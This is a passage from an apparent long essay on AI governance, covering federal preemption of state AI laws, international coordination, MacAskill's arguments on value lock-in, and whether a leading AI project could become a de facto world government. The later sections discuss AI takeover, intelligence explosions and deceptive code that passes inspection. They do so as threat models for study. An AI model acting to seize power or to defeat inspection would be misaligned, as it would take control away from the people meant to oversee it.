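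A floor would also close the gap in the July bill, if courts accept that a state rule for smaller models is more protective than no rule.

It can be hard to decide which of two laws is more protective. Suppose federal law requires developers to report all serious incidents within 15 days, while a state requires reports within three days, but only when someone is injured. The state's deadline is shorter, but the federal law covers more incidents. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or one provision at a time. This problem has existed in American medical privacy law for more than twenty years. The federal privacy rules leave "more stringent" state laws in force and list what makes a law more stringent, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. Hospitals still have to compare the two sets of rules provision by provision.

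Industry objects that a floor leaves companies with a patchwork of state laws. A developer could avoid most of the work by following the strictest version of each rule everywhere, but it would have to check again whenever a state passed a new law. Schruers says the goal is a harmonised national approach and preemption is only a means to it. Butler thinks Congress could achieve this by matching the strongest state protections in federal law. Courts could then set aside state rules only where they directly conflicted with federal law. This would reduce the differences between states, but the strictest state would in effect set policy for the whole country, including for voters who had rejected that policy.

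Fiefia suggests that states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division fits the evidence on learning fairly well, since most of the harms he would leave to states are common enough to measure. It also means uniform rules would do little for the small companies Schruers worries about. The rules those companies are most likely to face concern how businesses use AI, and all three versions of the federal bill leave such rules to the states.

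CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption sped up adoption half as much as CCIA assumes, the extra revenue would fall to roughly $280 billion. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging a bill that covers three subjects. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law.

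### What the next Congress might do

From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need. They would need many more Republicans to override a presidential veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for AI legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

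Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. He has not signed on to Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. All three speakers on the December panel doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. States may act sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more of them in November. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to bring his bill back.

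Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in May 2026 that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws that differ from each other, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). This is path dependence, because every state law gives some officials and companies a reason to keep it. But waiting could also let Congress learn whether companies changed their behaviour, if someone collects comparable records from California and New York before the end of 2027. By then, California's law will have been in force for two years and New York's for one.

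### Does AI need a central international body?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international agreements to examine six issues that bear on this question.

One reason to prefer a central body is that it can have more political power. The World Trade Organization can authorise a country to retaliate when another breaks the rules, so governments take its decisions seriously. An AI body with a similar power could influence countries that would ignore separate committees.

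Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation. A small country with five AI experts can't send them to meetings of ten organisations, but it might be able to follow one. Under a fragmented system, rich countries and large companies have more influence partly because they can afford to attend all the meetings.

A central body can be slow to agree on rules. The first round of world tariff negotiations took months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986 took more than seven years and involved over 100 governments. Large institutions can also adapt badly to new technology, and if a central body does, nothing else may be ready to replace it.

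A central body also has to choose between strict rules, which discourage countries from joining, and weak rules, which achieve little. To attract countries with different legal systems, for example, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI lets each one decide whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way.

A single forum would prevent forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. Forum shopping can give powerful countries more leverage, but it can also produce an agreement after talks elsewhere have failed. In the 1980s the United States and its allies moved negotiations on intellectual property into trade talks, where they had more leverage over poorer countries. In the 1990s, after arms control talks failed to ban landmines, campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated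 a ban elsewhere.

Separate policy bodies can also work against each other. When governments used a treaty to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced some of them with powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce the replacements under the same treaty. A central body might have noticed the conflict earlier, although the existing institutions did eventually fix it.

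Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in an inadequate one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching whether existing bodies were beginning to coordinate on their own. Their list of six issues does not settle the question, because they did not weight the issues, whose importance surely varies by subject. Speed, for instance, matters more for safety tests than for definitions of an incident.

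Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue in *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy* (2025) that consolidation is premature. They favour a network of governments, standards bodies and other organisations that work on different parts of the problem. This is an argument from option value, because keeping several arrangements open is useful while governments don't yet know which works best. The argument is weaker for urgent dangers that cross borders, where a network could take too long to agree on a response. A network also needs someone to compare what its members are doing, or it will have the drawbacks of variety and its members won't learn from their differences.

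### Do shared priorities lead to shared law?

The Bennett School's analysis of 1,041 policy documents suggests that international bodies have come to agree on their priorities without any central authority. But nearly every country in NATO or the African Union also belongs to the United Nations, so some of the same governments influence several sets of documents. International officials also tend to choose wording that everyone can accept. The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if nine unconnected groups had reached the same conclusion.

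Countries can agree that advanced models should be safe and still regulate different models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The table applies both thresholds to Epoch AI's estimates for three models.

| Model | Estimated calculations | Above the EU threshold? | Above the FRONTIER Act threshold? |
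|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The laws also define danger differently. The FRONTIER Act counts deaths, injuries and property damage, while the EU's idea of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Penalties differ too. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its transparency and audit rules, so a single violation would have to last at least 600 days to cost as much. Defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model could cost up to $10 million a day.

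Companies may behave more uniformly than the laws require. A developer can write one safety plan that satisfies California, the EU and its own policy, and use it everywhere. To find out whether governance is converging, researchers would therefore need to compare what governments say they want, what regulators enforce and what companies do.

### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other countries. It can happen when companies follow an EU rule worldwide because making a separate European version would cost more. Suppose following a rule costs a company $8 million worldwide or $3 million in Europe alone. The company will follow it worldwide if maintaining a second version would cost more than the $5 million difference. If it would cost less, customers outside Europe will get the unregulated product.

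The effect should therefore be strongest for rules on how developers train and test models, because the same model usually serves every country. It should be weaker for rules on how businesses use AI, because a recruitment company, for example, can turn on human review for applicants in France and leave it off in Texas.

EU rules can also spread when other governments copy them. The AI Act's main duties for AI in areas such as hiring and education apply to "high-risk" systems, and Colorado's 2024 act used the same category. South Korea's law has similar duties for "high-impact" AI.

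In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Duties due in August 2026 will now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies have less reason to redesign their products for a rule that is more than a year away. Colorado had replaced its high-risk rules two months earlier. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, with a grace period before fines, so it now has duties in force that the EU has not yet applied.

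The delays weaken the claim that EU rules set a world standard for using AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, but they are less relevant to the most capable models. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to meet them, although Meta refused. This is roughly what Bradford's theory predicts. But signing a European code doesn't prove that a company treats customers elsewhere the same way, and these companies had published safety policies before the code existed.

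### Uniformity that leaves room to change

Governments can get some of the benefits of common rules without fixing the rules permanently. A federal floor guarantees a minimum everywhere and lets states test stricter rules. But no state is allowed to try a weaker one, so states can't find out whether it would have worked just as well. If the floor is too high or requires the wrong thing, every state must follow it until Congress changes it.

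An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider. Under the June draft, the federal transparency and audit duties and the main limits on states would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both sides would have had a reason to negotiate, but a deadlocked Congress could have let the safety duties lapse just as states were starting to write new laws.

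Temporary rules can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. An expiry date is more useful if the law also requires someone to evaluate the rule's results before legislators vote on renewing it. Otherwise they will know little more than when they passed it, while companies will have organised their business around it.

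Under mutual recognition, governments keep their own rules but accept compliance with each other's. A developer whose model had passed an approved safety assessment in Britain would not have to repeat it in Japan. California's SB 53 contains a limited form of this, since state officials may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule the officials judge equivalent. Companies avoid duplicated work, and each government can still change its own rules.

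Recognition lets developers seek approval wherever it is easiest to get. Governments can limit this by agreeing on a minimum standard first and withdrawing recognition from any regulator that stops enforcing it. They also have to check one another. Ten governments negotiating in pairs would need 45 agreements, and a change in one government's rules could reopen nine of them. A small international body could check each regulator once on behalf of all the governments, without writing the rules itself. Recognition would suit audits and incident reports better than decisions about whether a dangerous model may be released, because one regulator's mistake about a release could affect every country.

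## Could an early choice bind the long-run future, and would variety prevent it?

Most early choices lose their influence over time. Legislatures repeal laws, and new companies overtake old ones. IBM dominated computing in the 1970s but no longer did by the 1990s, and even the QWERTY keyboard has lasted only about 150 years so far. A bad early choice of AI platform, benchmark or rule could therefore do harm for decades and still have no effect on people in the year 3000.

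The philosopher William MacAskill thinks some choices made this century could be exceptions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, could let people lock in parts of the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He recommends keeping many options open in the meantime. His critics doubt that anything lasts that long, and some think that trying to keep options open could itself cause lock-in.

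### Do the effects of today's choices wash out?

Sceptics say that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods, and the arithmetic supports them if the risk of reversal stays constant. A choice with a 1 per cent risk of reversal each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk below about 1 in 1.4 million. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) uses such a constant risk to work out when it is worth trying to influence the far future.

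Many people who accept this reasoning make an exception for human extinction, because nobody could reverse it. MacAskill finds the exception hard to defend. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were a half, the chance that our part of the universe would stay empty would be only a quarter. So preventing extinction mostly affects who lives here, and people who want to prevent it for the sake of the far future must believe that humans would do better than whoever replaced them.

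The same goes for a takeover by AI systems, which would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks that civilisation would be worse than a human one is already predicting the quality of the very distant future. This is a good reply to people who worry about AI takeover but call all other long-range predictions hopeless. It doesn't work against someone who thinks this prediction is hopeless too.

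MacAskill uses "persistent path-dependence" to describe effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that make the future predictably better or worse. He prefers the term to "lock-in" because rulers might be able to change a society but never want to. He expects the variance in the future's value (roughly, how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He bases that figure on his own judgement, not a model.

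### Why some choices might stop fading

Some of MacAskill's reasons concern control. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and courts reinterpret the documents they leave behind, but AGI could remove these obstacles. His main example is a dominant power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, stores copies of the AGI in several places, and reloads the original from time to time to check whether later versions have drifted. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

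Storing the copies reliably would be relatively easy. If each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, the chance of losing three or more in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000, and engineers could restore the damaged copies from the good ones. But all five would share any flaw in the original. If the makers described their wishes badly, the AGI would enforce the mistake. It would also have to improvise in situations that nobody had foreseen.

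The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response to MacAskill's earlier work. Cities, firms and nations can last for centuries, but their values change a great deal. Software can last forever, but it decays as the systems around it change. These comparisons aren't conclusive, because nobody tries to preserve a city's values by restoring them from a backup. They do show that immortality alone wouldn't keep values stable, and that somebody would have to keep working at it.

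Rival countries could also use AGI to enforce a treaty, so permanence doesn't require a single world ruler. Each side would have to trust machines that the other had helped to build. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard this could be. Contestants had to write code for a nuclear disarmament inspection, and the code had to look innocent but secretly let a country cheat. The winning program accepted an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead. MacAskill assumes that people will learn to read an AGI's inner workings well enough to rule out such tricks, but nobody knows whether they will.

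Longer lives would remove another source of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People change their minds, but they might gain the power to prevent that. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become incapable of doubt.

People could also design the minds that come after them, and the effect on the future depends heavily on how many people get to use that technology. A dictator could have all his subjects designed to approve of him, and would then not need a secret police. But if thousands of companies and communities designed minds for their own purposes, those minds could have a great variety of values.

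MacAskill's other reasons are that common sources of disruption could disappear. New inventions have often upset the existing order, but this would stop if people discovered everything there was to discover. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid blunders, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without a world government, borders could become permanent if defence became much easier than attack, which he thinks might be true between star systems. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and whoever arrived first might keep what they claimed.

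The idea that invention will end is the most speculative of these, since one unexpected invention could undo even a very old regime. Strong defences are more plausible, but they could preserve variety as easily as uniformity. They could let a thousand groups around different stars each keep their own way of life indefinitely, or let one group that had claimed all those stars hold them just as long.

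### Lock-in escape velocity

None of this technology exists yet, and a government that wanted to rule forever would have to survive until it did. MacAskill argues that leaders could use a short period of secure rule to secure a longer one. If they were safe for ten years, they could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

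Whether the process leads to permanent rule depends on how the leaders' risk of losing power changes over time. The table is based on an assumed 10 per cent chance that they lose power in the first ten years, with each period twice as long as the one before.

| Periods completed | Years in power | Chance of survival if each period carries a 10% risk | Chance of survival if the risk halves each period |
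|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |

If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the regime eventually falls, although it may take an extremely long time. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Leaders who want permanent rule therefore have to keep finding ways to make themselves safer, and past leaders ran out of ways. The Soviet Communist Party controlled the schools, the press and the police, but still lost power after 74 years. MacAskill's argument therefore still depends on the new technologies. Escape velocity would only let the process begin before they arrive.

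This gives a rough test for whether an early choice about AI could matter in the very long run. A company's lead in chatbots won't last a million years by itself, but it could have lasting effects if the company or its government were in charge when such technologies arrived. MacAskill makes a similar point about the founders of the United States. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years, and could last much longer if America is first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and bases permanent institutions on those values.

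Early laws could matter in the same way. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a companion essay by MacAskill, gives the example of whether AI systems can own property or can only be property. If most future beings are digital, a decision about AI rights would affect almost everybody. Companies that profited from owning AI systems would have a reason to resist change, as the British collieries did when they owned the coal wagons.

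Even if an early choice has lasting effects, people may not be able to predict whether those effects will be good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post sympathetic to much of his argument, objects that nobody is very sure what the world will look like after AGI. For example, a space treaty signed now might stop people from writing a better one later with the help of superintelligent advisers. If a group has a 52 per cent chance of backing the better of two permanent outcomes and a 48 per cent chance of backing the worse, its efforts are worth only 4 per cent of the difference between them. MacAskill could reply that 4 per cent of the whole future is still a great deal, but a slight bias in the group's judgement could turn the 52 into a 48, and its efforts would then do harm.

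### The case for keeping options open

MacAskill first argued for keeping options open in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compared the present to molten glass, which people can still shape before it sets. In the review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein relates this advice to our ignorance, reasoning that we shouldn't impose our judgements on future people because we don't know what they will value and they will probably understand more than we do.

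In the book, MacAskill recommends more political experiments and more cultural diversity. One model is the special economic zone that China set up in Shenzhen around 1980, where officials tried out market policies before the rest of the country adopted them. He also wants free speech, so that better moral ideas can spread by persuasion. His ideal is a "long reflection", in which a world safe from catastrophe might spend centuries working out what a good society is before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars.

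This resembles the case for keeping an untried technology available, but moral views are harder to test. A trial can show that one treatment cures more patients than another, but two communities can live by different values for a century and still disagree about which did better, because each will judge by its own values. Experiments are most useful where people already agree on part of the goal, such as reducing poverty or violence.

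MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives another reason to keep options open: the best futures may be much better than merely good ones. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, the future will be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing the risk of extinction would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much.

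This compares complete solutions to the two problems, and nobody has either one. If the same effort could remove either 40 per cent of the extinction risk or 1 per cent of the shortfall in quality, reducing the extinction risk would do slightly more good. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two goals have roughly similar priority.

He wants the world to reach what he calls viatopia, a state from which it can find its own way to a very good future. He doesn't have a particular ideal society in mind, and thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to one now. In viatopia, catastrophic risks would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and many futures would remain possible. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that this could begin with short periods of reflection that people use to arrange longer ones, a benign version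 of lock-in escape velocity.

Several of MacAskill's proposals would postpone decisions. He would delay large claims to resources in space and put expiry dates on major new laws and institutions. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years, so that the dead could not govern the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

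### Protecting an open future

Keeping the future open requires lasting protection from people who would like to close it. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox: people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Expiry dates don't remove the difficulty. If a law that protects minority ways of life must be renewed every 20 years, and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success, the law has only a 39 per cent chance of lasting 200 years.

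Constitutions already deal with a small version of this problem. Since 1949, Germany's has barred amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, while leaving almost everything else open to change. A similar approach could protect an open future by making a few procedures permanent, such as free speech and the right to leave a community, and letting people decide the rest.

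But those procedures favor some ways of life over others. A religious community that wants to raise its children without outside influence would find it harder to survive under them than a liberal city would. Supporters of an open future have to admit that their rules would exclude some ways of life, though they can still argue that a dictator would exclude far more.

The other difficulty is that any body powerful enough to stop every country and company from settling space for centuries could probably do many other things too. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning about a global totalitarian state. Its leaders could keep power by avoiding all change, because they would have no free countries to compare themselves with and no rivals to punish them for stagnating. A world government set up to protect reflection might not become such a state, but if it did, people would have little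 help from outside.

### Hanson's objection to managed competition

Hanson agrees with MacAskill that the world needs more political and institutional experiments, but disagrees about who should set the terms. MacAskill thinks moral views should spread through reason, reflection and empathy, not because the people who hold them have more children or win more wars. He even considers international limits on how populous one country may become, much as antitrust laws stop one company from dominating a market.

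Hanson thinks that choosing which forms of competition to allow is itself a way of controlling values. A rule that lets ideas spread by argument but not by birth rates favours the values of people who are good at arguing. He suspects that many supporters of such rules believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose an open contest. He exempts MacAskill, whom he considers less sure of himself. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past. A central power strong enough to manage the contest could end up freezing the result, and Hanson thinks this would happen much sooner than competition alone would make values converge.

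One reply is that a ban on conquest does shape which values survive, but so does permitting conquest. MacAskill argues that without any rules, the ideologies that produced the greatest military power would try to eliminate the others. A ban leaves many more values in existence.

Rules also differ in how much central power they need. Countries have imperfectly enforced the norm against conquest through alliances and sanctions, without a world government. A limit on national populations would require someone to interfere with births or migration on a huge scale. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against population limits and a centuries-long reflection than against rules that stop one group from destroying the rest.

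### Variety without selection

In later essays on what he calls cultural drift, Hanson makes a different objection, which applies to experiments themselves. Evolution needs both variety and selection, the process that makes better variants more common. Many separate cultures won't improve if the failing ones carry on as before.

If a culture changes one important custom in each generation, and 60 per cent of changes make things worse, a single world culture has a 40 per cent chance of improving in each generation. With ten independent cultures, the chance that at least one improves is 99.4 per cent. The others can then copy it, but if they don't, the variety is wasted, as with state AI laws.

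Hanson thinks the modern world has lost much of its cultural variety and much of the selection between cultures. Educated people everywhere read similar things and copy one another, so national cultures have moved towards a world monoculture. Peace, wealth and medicine have also weakened selection, because a country with harmful customs no longer starves or is conquered by its neighbours. His main evidence is falling birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at 1.4 each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. After five generations, the population is 13 per cent of its original size.

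However, the customs that spread are not always the ones people have reason to want. MacAskill points out that a society isn't morally better because it has more children or grows faster. A culture that denied women any choice about motherhood might spread quickly and still be a worse place to live. Hanson can answer that a culture that keeps shrinking will eventually have nobody left to enjoy its good values. That is a fair point, but it only means that a culture must sustain itself, which many different cultures could do.

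Selection also works in gentler ways than war and famine. People move to countries with better government, and governments copy policies that succeed elsewhere. The monoculture is also incomplete. The Amish population in North America doubles about every 20 years, and Hanson himself thinks that small, separate religious groups with large families may eventually replace today's mainstream. If so, variety and selection are both still operating, though perhaps in a direction that neither he nor MacAskill would like.

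### When competition does the choosing

Other writers worry that selection is too effective. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which competition gradually eliminates everything people care about. In one, software copies of human minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this is more efficient, until no conscious minds are left. In another, minds that work all the time displace those that also spend time on humour, music and friendship.

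Growing slightly more slowly can eventually leave a population far outnumbered. Two populations of digital minds might start out equal in number, with one putting all its resources into growth and growing by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends some on music and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years, the first will outnumber the second by about 96 to 1.

Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition produces an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before, with the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although no group had ever decided that humanity should.

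In that case the world began with a great variety of hunter-gatherer societies, but this variety didn't protect them. Farming societies also differed in their languages, gods and laws, so competition removed one kind of variety and left others. Competition tends to gradually remove the differences that affect who wins.

One objection is that many inefficient customs survive today. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. Assadi replies that the present may be unusual, because most people live far enough above subsistence to tolerate some inefficiency, and technology changes so fast that selection rarely has time to eliminate such customs. If growth and invention slowed, competition could have that time. MacAskill instead expects the end of invention to make it easier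 for rulers to keep things as they are. Which of them is right depends on whether anyone is in control by then.

Assadi says three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are competitive but harmful. Strong cooperation between independent groups could do the same, much as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey draw lots for fishing spots and rotate through them daily without any outside authority. Or defence could become so easy that a group could safely ignore its competitors. Similarly, some islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers because farmers could not reach them.

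If an evolutionary future is certain unless a lasting world government, cooperation or defence prevents it, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail. With a 60 per cent chance that no world government lasts, a 50 per cent chance that cooperation then fails too, and a 50 per cent chance that defence doesn't help either, that is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 per cent. For the result to be below 1 per cent with three equal chances of failure, each would have to be under about 22 per cent. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers, and his assumption that nothing else could help may be too strong, since customs sometimes last for centuries under competition. But his argument shows how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility.

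He also leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be. Competition has produced much of what people now enjoy, and nearly everyone alive today descends from those malnourished farmers. Preventing such a future might be impossible, or might require the kind of world government that Caplan feared.

*What is lock-in?* reports a classification by the philosopher Toby Ord that covers both dangers. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes a world that most people don't want. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anybody wants the world they live in, but they cannot coordinate to change it. (Ord's third type is a desired dystopia, where people are content with a world that falls far short of what they could have had.) Having many independent groups gives some protection against an enforced dystopia but makes an undesired one more likely, because more groups have to agree before any of them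 can safely stop competing.

### When one actor can cause a catastrophe

Independent groups can also be dangerous more directly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and among billions of people a few would have used it. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that it does.

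He hypothesises that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He calls the present world semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

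If ten actors have a dangerous technology and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will misuse it that year is about 1 per cent. With a thousand actors, the chance is 63 per cent. A variety of motives makes this worse, because one person who wants a catastrophe is enough to cause it.

The result changes if the danger is a seizure of power that others can resist. A single holder of a powerful technology might have a 10 per cent chance of trying to rule the world with it. If ten equally strong actors each have the same chance, and success takes at least six of them, the probability that six or more will try is about 1 in 7,000. This assumes that they decide independently, which allies would not. Still, adding actors can reduce the danger when each can block the others, though it increases the danger when any one of them can do the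 damage alone.

Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that a general defence against such technologies would need much stronger policing and global governance, including constant surveillance of everyone. That would greatly strengthen anyone who wanted to make their own values permanent. He also lists narrower measures. For example, governments could allow a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for everyone else, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Such measures would only work against dangers people had already foreseen.

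### Two kinds of variety

The arguments for and against variety often concern different things. MacAskill mostly wants variety in values and ways of life, while Bostrom's hypothesis is a reason to limit how many people hold dangerous capabilities. A world can have many values and ways of life even if few people hold those capabilities.

| | Few actors hold dangerous capabilities | Many actors hold dangerous capabilities |
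|---|---|---|
| **Many ways of life** | Nuclear weapons today | Bostrom's world of easily made bombs |
| **Few ways of life** | A global dictatorship | Armed rivals that competition has made alike |

A dangerous technology can be limited to a few holders without making ways of life less varied. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, yet other countries have kept their own languages, religions and laws. People don't need nuclear weapons to try a new system of schooling or a different kind of family. Likewise, a rule that lets only a few companies make DNA takes very little away from anyone's way of life.

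A drawback of the separation is that people without dangerous capabilities depend on the restraint of those who have them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia invaded 20 years later. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads and might not have been able to use them, so keeping them might not have prevented the war. But its experience makes it harder to persuade countries that they can safely let others keep such weapons.

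The two kinds of variety are harder to separate with AI than with nuclear weapons. The same foundation model may be able to teach a child in Yoruba, run a small company and help design a virus. If its developer releases it as an open-weight model, communities everywhere can adapt it to their own values, but anyone who wants help designing a virus can try to remove its safeguards. If only a few companies may run it, they can block such help more easily, but they also decide what the model teaches the child. Developers could separate the two better, for instance by leaving detailed virology out of the data they use to train open-weight models. That would protect a great deal of variety while giving up little, as long as the dangerous knowledge is narrow enough to leave out. It would not work for general abilities such as planning or persuasion, which a school, a business and a would-be dictator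 can all use.

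## Would one leading AI project close off more options than several?

A single AI project could come about if one developer got so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered, or if a government merged the leading developers. Either way, a small group of people would decide who else could use the most advanced AI, and on what terms. Supporters of a merger accept this because they think several competing projects would be more likely to build something nobody can control.

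### How a lead could become decisive

The power a lead gives a developer depends on how fast AI is improving. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every year, a developer with a four-month lead is 26 per cent ahead of its nearest rival. If the measure doubles every month, the same four months put it 16 times ahead.

AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems took over most AI research, since each improved system would help build the next. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill argues that a large enough explosion could turn the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government. Whoever trains an AGI has to decide who interprets its written principles when they are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. The board would then control the AGI and the superintelligence that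 followed. MacAskill thinks such a project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army quickly and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Whether to give power back, for example by publishing its models, would be up to the project.

MacAskill calls this speculative, and it assumes that the project can make its AI do what the board wants. He thinks the outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is. If monthly doubling stopped after six months, a rival four months behind would catch up four months later, unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent that. Concentration means how little the project relies on outsiders. A project that still needs new chips from other countries has to keep their support.

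The type of organisation running the project matters too. A private company is the least likely to rule the world, because its government has an army and can take the company over. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding the equipment for making chips. A coalition would be harder to restrain from outside, because the countries that make the equipment could be members. Its members would therefore have to do more to restrain one another.

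So far, AI has helped with research without any developer visibly pulling away in Epoch AI's comparisons, although those would miss a model that a developer kept private. AI agents can already improve training methods when people have defined the problem and the score, as in the 2026 experiments on known faults in AI behaviour. But a large gain on one task may do little for the whole. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation in the training of Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. In general, if AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

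1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s).

If AI did half the work 100 times faster, research would go only about twice as fast. If it did 99 per cent of the work at that speed, research would go about 50 times faster. Small gains today are therefore weak evidence against an explosion later, because most of the acceleration would come as AI took over the last of the work. Experiments that need scarce chips could keep the share of work AI does well below 99 per cent, however capable it became.

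### What merging would change

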